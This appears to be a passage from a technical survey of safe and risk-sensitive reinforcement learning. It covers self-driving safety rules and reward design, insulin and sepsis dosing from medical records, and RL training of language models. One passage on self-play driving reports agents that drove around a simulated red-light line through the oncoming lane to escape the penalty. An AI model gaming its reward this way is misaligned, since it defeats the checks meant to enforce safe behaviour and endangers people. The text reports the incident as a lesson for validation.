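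If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation.

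Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- The rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it responds and reaches 21 m/s.
- It needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car travels 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops.

The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 13 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers to agree on such braking values with regulators. A low value makes the car leave gaps that other drivers will keep filling, while a high one may leave too little room to stop on a wet road.

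RSS is a safety constraint with an uncertainty set that contains every braking rate up to B. The rule has to hold for all of these rates, however unlikely, so the check doesn't need an estimate of p. Like other shields, it works whatever the learned policy proposes.

Mobileye has applied RSS to 37 types of situation that lead to crashes, which together cover about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in a US database. This analysis, by the developer of RSS, tests whether the rules make sense in each situation but doesn't measure how often a real car would follow them.

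A car can also break the driving rules if its sensors miss something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent systems. Suppose each system makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But if 1% of each system's errors come from heavy rain that makes both fail at once, they fail together about once in 3 million hours, or 300 times as often. The car's safety therefore depends on an assumption about how often weather makes both systems fail together, which the driving rules do not address.

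### How far a car must drive to prove that it is safe

Instead of proving safety with rules, developers could drive a long way and count the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer, so the test would have to cover 30 billion miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at that speed would need about 114 years.

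Even these distances are too short for a firm conclusion. By the 3/n rule given earlier for runs without a bad event, 95% confidence takes about three times the distance, or 90 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers and 90 billion to show that it is 1,000 times safer. If engineers then change the planning software, they have to start again, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

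Road tests can show whether a car is better than people at avoiding less serious crashes long before they can show whether it kills fewer people, because those crashes are more common. In the United States, human drivers travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. If a self-driving car travels 2.5 million km on comparable roads without such a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

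Simulation makes it practical to test a car over billions of miles, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. A simulator could predict the crash rate of one driving policy perfectly and still miss crashes caused by a new policy, which might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the old policy never made that manoeuvre, nobody would have checked whether simulated drivers respond to it as real ones do.

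### What published rewards imply about crashes

The variance argument assumes that designers would choose a large enough penalty if they could. In the April 2021 preprint *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined what designers had chosen in 19 research papers.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. The rewards for these trips determine the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, a trip with a crash earns −40 and a parked car earns 0. Driving then breaks even at four successful trips per crash, or one crash per 45 km. For driving to break even at one crash per 829,000 km, a trip with a crash would have to earn about −829,000 points.

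Nine of the papers gave enough detail for this calculation.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour staying parked over crashing halfway? | 2 of 9 papers passed |
| Does it demand safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old? | 0 of 9 papers passed |
| Does it avoid rewarding habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as a stand-in for good driving? | At least 13 of 19 papers failed |

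Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. But neither caveat comes close to explaining a factor of several thousand.

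The third check matters because behaviour that is usually good can be wrong in an emergency. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

A practical argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. These remedies address the agent's failure to move, but a penalty at its true value still causes the variance problem.

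### Self-play at scale

The best evidence for maximizing plain expected return in driving comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025), which trained a driver without any human data in a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

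Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one neural network controls all of them. PPO trains this network to maximise a weighted reward. Agents earn points for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and lose points for colliding, leaving the road, running red lights and driving jerkily. The objective has no risk measure, worst-case term or separate safety constraint.

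The simulator randomises the size and handling of each vehicle, the traffic lights, and the weights in each agent's reward. One agent may be very cautious while another is penalised only slightly for running a red light, and neither can see the other's weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The network therefore trains extensively with bad drivers, but it still learns to do well on average across them.

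Most driving is uneventful, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used an algorithm that discards about 80% of the recorded steps and keeps those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. This doubled the speed of training, and their experiments suggest that it also made the driving policy more robust.

In a long simulated test, the trained driver travelled over 3 million km between incidents. That is more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers in the United States, but the comparison favours Gigaflow because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had reduced the random disturbances used in training. As with KataGo, results against copies of itself are weak evidence of how the driver copes with unfamiliar road users.

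Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, is a harder test. Gigaflow's driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, which was better than the previous best result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to simulated cars that swerved into the driver or to scenarios that began with a collision already in progress, and they judge that the driver could have avoided five.

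| Driver | Distance per incident | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow among copies of itself | Over 3,000,000 km | Collision or leaving the road |
| People in the United States | About 829,000 km | Crash reported to the police |
| People in San Francisco | About 24,800 km | Crash in a study of ride-hailing trips |
| Gigaflow in Waymax | Under 900 km | Collision that the researchers judged avoidable |

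The last figure is a rough calculation from the five avoidable collisions and the length of the scenarios, each under 100 metres. It is also an unfair estimate of everyday driving, because the simulated cars sometimes behave strangely and the recorded data contain errors. Still, the distance per incident differs by a factor of more than 3,000 between the first and last rows, so neither figure can be taken as the crash rate on a real road.

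### Why a small penalty can work

Gigaflow seems to be a counterexample to the argument that a crash penalty has to exceed 1/p. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a similar reward in detail. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. A car that collides at 10 m/s loses at most 2 points, which it could earn back from waypoints in only about 40 seconds, and it also loses whatever it would have earned later. Yet the paper's better model had about as many collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow's driver on three sets of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator.

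This is probably because the agent makes a new decision in every state, and most crashes happen after the car has been in a state where the danger is high. Suppose a lorry is pulling out and a car that keeps going has a 10% chance of hitting it. If braking takes 2 seconds and the penalty for a crash is equivalent to 40 seconds, the expected penalty for keeping going is 4 seconds. The agent should therefore brake, and it will meet this situation often enough in training to learn that.

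If the chance of a crash is instead 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty is 0.0004 seconds, so the agent would not give up even a hundredth of a second to avoid the risk. A small penalty therefore deters the agent from large, obvious risks but not from small ones, which determine whether a car has a fatal accident once in a million hours or once in a billion. The argument from 2016 still holds for these small risks.

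### What self-play doesn't teach

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a driver like Gigaflow's for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. Their models scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The models had about a tenth as many parameters and far less training, so this is not a clean replication, and the individual failures are more informative than the scores.

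- **Red lights:** The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty. Most of the others came from a difference between how CARLA and the training simulator define a violation.
- **Priority:** In 63 tests, a car on a main road met one that should have given way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the behaviour in only one test.
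- **Pedestrians:** The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases.

The cars had learned to avoid each other but not which car has priority. This works if all the cars come from the same training run, but a human driver with priority will not expect to yield. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the cars' collision rates are too high for real roads and that the cars rely too much on others to cooperate.

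A little human data may correct such habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reward agents for reaching their goals safely and keep their driving similar to that in 30 minutes of human recordings. They report that the agents coordinate with recorded human drivers not seen in training. Recorded drivers can't react to the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a test with live drivers.

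Other gaps lie in the simulator. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow gives pedestrians the same equations of motion as cars, and instead trains each type of road user with its own equations. Gigaflow also gives its driver the positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on simulated camera images and reports that the driving skills carry over to real images after a small adaptation.

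### A different objective for each layer

Expected return is a reasonable objective for training the part of the system that plans ordinary driving. It lets the agent practise for billions of simulated kilometres, and the simulator can make dangerous situations common enough to learn from. The designer still has to vary the simulated drivers widely and include some human data.

While the car is on the road, a separate check should enforce hard limits against a bounded worst case, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does. Very small risks barely affect the learned policy, but a rule about braking distance applies however small the risk is. The check has to cover more than distance, because a car can run a red light at an empty junction while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

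Validation needs limits on measured harm, such as crashes per million kilometres, with a confidence bound and a separate count for each kind of harm. The training reward is a poor substitute because it can miss violations. The cars that drove around the red line received no penalty in training, and the problem was discovered because CARLA used its own method to count violations.

Developers can also count how often a safety driver has to take over, which happens far more often than a crash. But Knox and colleagues point out that a nervous safety driver raises this count while preventing collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that near misses may not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases. A low count is therefore a reason to continue testing, but it can't replace the 90 million miles.

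## Medical dosing

A doctor can't give patients dangerous doses to see what happens. Hosni and Asuai recommend safe reinforcement learning for dosing because the agent must respect hard limits even while it learns. In practice, the agent often learns from medical records instead of from patients, which changes the precautions needed.

Insulin dosing illustrates the difficulties. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes take a steady background supply (basal insulin) and extra doses with meals (bolus insulin). Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can kill within hours, while too little leads to high blood glucose, which mostly does its damage over years.

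Learning to dose insulin by trial and error would take far too long. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) cites two algorithms that needed 1,530 and 7,000 days of simulated data, or more than 4 and 19 years. Patients also respond differently to insulin, and children, for example, tend to be more sensitive to it than adults.

The effects of a dose are delayed too. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. At 200 mg/dL, a controller aiming for 120 gives 1.6 units. An hour later glucose has fallen only to 180, so the controller gives another 1.2 units. Together the two doses lower glucose to 60, which is too low. The agent can avoid this only if its state includes the insulin still active, as it does in Emerson and colleagues' study.

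### Glucose targets as constraints

Clinicians have already agreed on two limits for low glucose. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) presents targets from an international panel of doctors, researchers and people with diabetes. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines use the same two limits for most adults.

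| Glucose, mg/dL | Most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Older or high-risk people |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 (target range) | Over 70% of the time | Over 50% |
| Below 70 | Under 4% | Under 1% |
| Below 54 | Under 1% | No separate target |
| Above 180 | Under 25% | No separate target |
| Above 250 | Under 5% | Under 10% |

These targets translate easily into a constrained MDP. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. Let C₁ be the number of readings below 70 in a day and C₂ the number below 54. The problem for most adults is then

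maximise E[readings from 70 to 180] subject to E[C₁] ≤ 11.5 and E[C₂] ≤ 2.9

For an older patient, the limit on C₁ drops to 2.9. The order of priorities matches clinical practice. Battelino and colleagues advise bringing low glucose within its target first, then increasing time in range.

Because these constraints limit only averages, a patient who spends 58 minutes below 70 every day (4% of the day) counts the same as one who spends 6.7 hours there on one night a week. If long episodes are the main worry, the designer needs another cost function that measures their length.

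Researchers often put the danger into the reward instead. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* is an example: this 2026 paper describes avoiding hypoglycaemia as a hard constraint but enforces it with a penalty of 15,000 points when predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or lower. It also uses a clinical risk index:

risk = 10 × f(g)², where f(g) = 1.509 × (ln(g)^1.084 − 5.381)

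Here g is the glucose reading. The index is about 8 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. If the reward subtracts this index at every reading, the large penalty equals the total for about 670 readings at 250 mg/dL. This strongly deters doses that are likely to cause a severe low. But if a dose has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the expected penalty is only 15 points, less than for one reading at 250, so the agent has little reason to avoid small risks, as with crash penalties in driving.

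Other designs combine a risk preference with separate limits. The controller in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) has a setting for risk sensitivity and caps each dose. It predicts glucose with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Its tests included ten virtual adults. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) add two safety mechanisms to the standard algorithm PPO, one that guides the agent in advance and one that corrects it afterwards.

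### Why records call for a different kind of caution

An agent that learns from records can't harm anyone during training, but it may later recommend doses that the records say little about.

Suppose the records contain three doses for patients in a similar condition, and the results of each dose have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Dose | Times recorded | Average result | Average minus two standard errors |
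|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 500 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 units | 100 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 8 units | 2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

An ordinary agent picks 8 units because two patients did well on that dose, possibly by luck. If it can choose among many rarely used doses, it is likely to find one that looks good by chance. Through the Bellman equation, this inflated estimate then raises the estimated values of the earlier decisions that lead to it.

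The last column gives a rough lower limit for each dose's true average, and 4 units is best by this measure. Choosing by the lower limit is a form of robust reinforcement learning in which the uncertainty set contains the models that fit the records. The set includes a wider range of models for doses with little data, so the agent avoids unfamiliar doses even if nobody has labelled them dangerous.

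This protects against uncertainty about a dose's average effect but not against random variation in its outcomes. If the records clearly show that a dose helps on average but causes a severe low in 1% of cases, the lower limit on its average may still be high. The designer also needs a risk measure or a constraint to account for the severe lows. Keramati and colleagues studied how to learn CVaR policies in simulated treatment in 2020, but a simulator can generate as many bad outcomes as training requires, while real records may contain too few. If a severe low happens once in 1,000 days, there is an 81% chance that 208 days of one patient's records contain none.

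### Offline learning on virtual patients

Emerson and colleagues tested three offline methods on 30 virtual patients, divided equally among children, adolescents and adults. For each patient, they generated 208 days of data with a PID controller that set the insulin doses. They added random variation so that the data contained a wider range of doses.

The three methods stay close to the data in different ways. BCQ considers only actions similar to the recorded ones. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the records. TD3-BC favors high-value actions but penalizes departures from the recorded ones. The table compares them with the PID controller and SAC-RNN, which learned by trial and error. Each test lasted ten simulated days, and a failure means glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL.

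| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Tests that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC kept patients in range for about 53 more minutes each day than the PID controller, with slightly less time at low glucose. CQL had the least time at low glucose but also less time in range than the PID controller. SAC-RNN did worse than in earlier studies, partly because Emerson and colleagues tested the final version of each policy, while earlier researchers picked the best version found during training. Emerson and colleagues argue that the final version better represents a device that keeps adapting to its user.

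Staying close to recorded doses is safe only if those doses were reasonably safe. When Emerson and colleagues generated the data with a poorly tuned PID controller, TD3-BC still improved on that controller, raising time in range by 3.9 percentage points and cutting time at low glucose by 4.7 points. But its time in range was 13.2 points lower than when it was trained on the best controller's data, and its time at low glucose was 8.1 points higher. That increase alone is twice the 4% limit.

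Small errors in the records can also mislead the agent. In another test, the glucose sensor stopped working for up to half an hour once or twice a day, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with the target value. TD3-BC could not distinguish these from real readings, and its time in range fell by up to 7.3 points.

### Patients who were not in the training data

Emerson and colleagues trained a separate policy for each virtual patient. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others. They considered a policy safe if patients spent over 80% of the time in range and had an average risk index below 5.

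| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points of time in range. The exception, PCPO, had never learned to control glucose. Training on a single patient is a severe test, so a designer with varied records could expect a smaller drop.

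Kwon and colleagues' shield produced its 13–14% gains in patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps. For type 1 diabetes, it added 8 points for PPO-Lag and 5 for CPO. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse, because a large correction for a high caused a low, which led to extra food and another high.

The learned shield penalises doses that it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the prediction is more than 10 mg/dL too high with probability at most α, any dose that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above throughout the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 1% and 20 decisions a day, this guarantee still allows a low about every five days. The shield also pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it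 overcorrect.

### Insulin trials in hospitals

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 people hospitalised for type 2 diabetes, then tried its learned policy with patients. One neural network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to treatment. A second learned to choose doses by using the first as a simulator and by imitating doctors' prescriptions. The imitation keeps its doses close to those doctors prescribe, much like the penalty in TD3-BC.

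The predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, or 38 mg/dL. A patient with a predicted glucose of 100 mg/dL could easily be below 70, so the predictions alone would be a weak safeguard.

In a five-day trial with 16 patients, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time at low glucose barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from hospital meals and closer attention. No patient had a severe low, but with 16 patients, the true risk of one over five days could be as high as 17%.

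In a larger, later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to an AI system or to senior doctors for five days. The trial shares several researchers and a hospital with RL-DITR and builds on an earlier proof-of-concept study, but Ying and colleagues describe the system more broadly as AI-based decision support.

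| Result | AI system | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time from 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Patients with a severe low | 0 | 0 |

Time in range was an estimated 2.7 points higher with the AI system than with the doctors (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance that a lower end of the interval above −6 would show that the system was not meaningfully worse than the doctors. They set no such margin for low glucose, so the trial is weaker evidence on safety.

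Doctors reviewed every recommendation and accepted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system only under supervision. It also provides little evidence about which objective works best. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials that includes this one, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods.

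### Sepsis and the problem of judging a policy from records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure drops and doctors give drugs called vasopressors to raise it. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of vasopressors and fluids. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

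This objective is risk-neutral, but a risk measure would hardly change it because a run can end in only two ways, as in Go. Critics mainly objected to how the system was evaluated.

Researchers use importance sampling to estimate how a new policy would perform without using it on patients. They give more weight to patient records in which the doses resemble those the policy would choose. For each recorded dose, they divide the probability that the new policy would choose it by the probability that the doctor would, then multiply these ratios over the patient's stay to get the record's weight.

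Suppose the new policy always recommends the same dose, and at each of ten decisions doctors chose that dose half the time. Only one patient in 1,024 received all ten recommended doses, and every other patient gets a weight of zero. In a database of 13,000 patients, the estimate then depends on about 13 people, and one more death among them would change the estimated death rate by nearly 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also used a version of importance sampling to evaluate RL-DITR before testing it on patients.

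More records would reduce this error, but they would not fix a problem caused by how doctors choose treatments. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors see 1,000 patients of each kind and give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| Group | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
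| Received the drug | 900 | 100 | 360 + 5 = 365 | 36.5% |
| Did not receive it | 100 | 900 | 50 + 90 = 140 | 14.0% |

The drug helps both kinds of patient, but an agent without data on how ill they are would estimate that it more than doubles the death rate. This is called confounding. Statistical lower limits don't protect against it, because they account only for chance variation in the records.

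Another common check is whether patients do better when their doctor's dose matches the policy's. Wang and colleagues found that they did for RL-DITR. This result is encouraging, but confounding could also produce it, since patients who are easy to treat tend to receive typical doses and to do well.

### Finding treatments to avoid

In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues proposed a more modest use of records, to identify treatments to avoid instead of recommending the best one. Their method looks for "dead ends", states from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. If a treatment is very likely to lead to a dead end, the system warns against it and leaves the doctor to choose among the others.

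A system needs reliable estimates from the records for all 25 dose combinations to recommend the best one, but to warn against one, it needs good evidence only about that combination and at least one safer alternative. The warning method is closer to a shield than to an ordinary policy, although it learns its rule from data.

Confounding can still mislead the system. In the example above, it might warn doctors against a drug that saves lives, because they gave the drug mostly to the patients closest to death.

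### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin. OVISS, a reinforcement learning study published in *JAMA* in 2025, looked for the best time to add vasopressin, which is a narrower question than the AI Clinician addressed. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy favoured adding it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37.

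A choice between starting a drug and waiting is easier to study in records than a choice among dozens of dose combinations, because more patients will have received each option. But the study still depended on records, and *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret such research, urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with no benefit. The guide adds that the study's result is plausible because some earlier studies support the idea that timing matters.

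VASSPR, a randomised trial, compares hospital-wide strategies of starting vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, according to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*. If the lower threshold reduces deaths, that would support starting earlier, but it would not show whether a learned policy that picks a different time for each patient does better than one fixed threshold. To test that, researchers would have to randomise patients between the learned policy and a simple rule.

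### Limits for each patient

A policy can meet a safety limit on average but exceed it for individual patients. Suppose nine patients spend 2% of their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL and one spends 20%. The average is 3.8%, which meets the 4% limit, but the tenth patient has low glucose for almost five hours a day.

The 2025 insulin trial shows a similar spread. Patients in the AI group spent an average of 3.3% of their time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Since nobody can spend less than 0% of the time in that range, a standard deviation this large means at least one patient spent about 9% or more there. The same calculation gives about 11% for the doctors' group, so the problem is not specific to AI. The data also cover only five days, while Battelino and colleagues recommend collecting 14.

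The remedy is to write a separate constraint for each patient:

E[C | patient i] ≤ dᵢ for every patient i

The limit dᵢ can differ between patients, which fits Battelino and colleagues' advice to personalise the targets. An older patient might have a limit of 1% and a younger one 4%. Lagrangian training then gives each patient a separate Lagrange multiplier. In the example of ten patients, a single multiplier would fall because the average is within the limit, but the tenth patient's own multiplier would keep rising until the policy became more cautious for that patient. Separate limits also prevent training from meeting the average by using a safe policy for some patients and a risky one for others.

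This works only for patients in the training data. For a new patient, the policy needs to take the patient's history and personal limit as inputs, and someone has to monitor whether it stays within that limit. If no available policy can stay within the limit, averaging the limit over more patients would only hide the problem, and the patient needs a different treatment or closer supervision from a doctor.

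### What commercial insulin systems use

The automated insulin systems already in everyday use connect a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and adjust the basal dose, but users still have to enter their meals. Emerson and colleagues reported in 2022 that most commercial systems used classical control methods, not reinforcement learning.

Some systems, including Medtronic's 670G and 780G, use PID control. Others use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a model of the patient, plans the best doses for the next few hours, gives the first dose and plans again with the next reading. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial of one such algorithm, developed in Cambridge and used in the CamAPS FX system.

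Emerson and colleagues describe PID and predictive controllers as robust and easy to interpret, but PID controllers tend to give too much insulin after meals, and predictive controllers usually rely on simplified models of the body. Reinforcement learning could improve on both by using more information about the patient. Before it could replace them, trials would have to show that it keeps low glucose within each patient's limit, because the existing controllers already have years of evidence from real patients.

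## Training language models

Hosni and Asuai's pairings leave out the training of language models, which is now among the largest uses of reinforcement learning. No single objective suits all of this training, because a wrong answer to a practice maths problem harms nobody, but one piece of dangerous advice can harm someone.

In this setting, the policy is the language model. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so the environment adds no randomness after the prompt. Returns vary because the model picks tokens at random.

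### Learned rewards and checked answers

The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model on examples of good responses.
2. Ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices.
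3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores.

The second step assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores. If the scores differ by 2, people choose the better response 88% of the time. The third step usually maximises

E[r] − w × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the model that the first step produced, and w sets its strength.

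The other source of reward is a program that checks answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or by running the model's code. The program gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so GRPO reinforces each correct answer with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 0.25.

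Expected reward is the default objective in both cases. When the reward comes from checking answers, it equals the chance of being right, just as a Go program's expected reward equals its chance of winning.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary training can make a model more accurate on its first try but make its answers less varied. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and tested it on six sets of maths problems. Its accuracy on a single try rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 27.9% to 21.0%.

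The second measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of tries, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, while a model that solves every problem in 30% of tries has a pass@1 of only 30% but a pass@10 of 97%. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues for training on pass@k, with a reward of 1 if any of the k answers is correct, because users typically try several times and look for an answer that works.

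Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, train models with this reward. They divide the sampled answers into groups of k and give every answer in a group the reward of the group's best one, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one in its group. To save computing power, they then reuse each answer in several groups, and finally replace the sampling of groups with a formula. For example, if 2 of 16 answers are correct and k = 4, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible groups contain no correct answer, so 45% contain at least one. They report that training a 7-billion-parameter model this way improved pass@k without lowering pass@1.

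That result may not hold in general. When p rises slightly, pass@k rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 10, this factor is 9.1 for a problem with p = 1%, 3.9 at 10% and 0.02 at 50%. Pass@k training therefore gives much more weight to hard problems and almost none to those the model solves half the time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower pass@1, because the changes that help on hard problems can conflict with those that would raise average accuracy.

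Jiang and colleagues use a smoother objective:

maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

This objective is entropic risk with the sign of β reversed, so raising β gives more weight to the best returns instead of the worst. A problem that the model solves once in ten tries has a value of 0.10 under the mean, 0.25 at β = 2 and 0.71 at β = 8.

They first tested the objective on a choice among 100 actions. The best action gave a reward of 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on another that gave 0.6, much as a language model starts out strongly favouring some outputs. The policy's reward stayed at 0.6 unless β was at least 4, when it found the best action, although very large values slowed learning. The next table gives average results on the six sets of maths problems.

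| Model | Before training: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | Risk-seeking version: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training improved pass@32 without reducing first-try accuracy (pass@1), except for a negligible drop in the smallest model. Another pass@k method reached a higher pass@32 on the 7B model, 51.0%, with a pass@1 of 26.2%. On two other models, the risk-seeking version still did worse than the untrained model when both had very many tries. The study only tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and only on maths.

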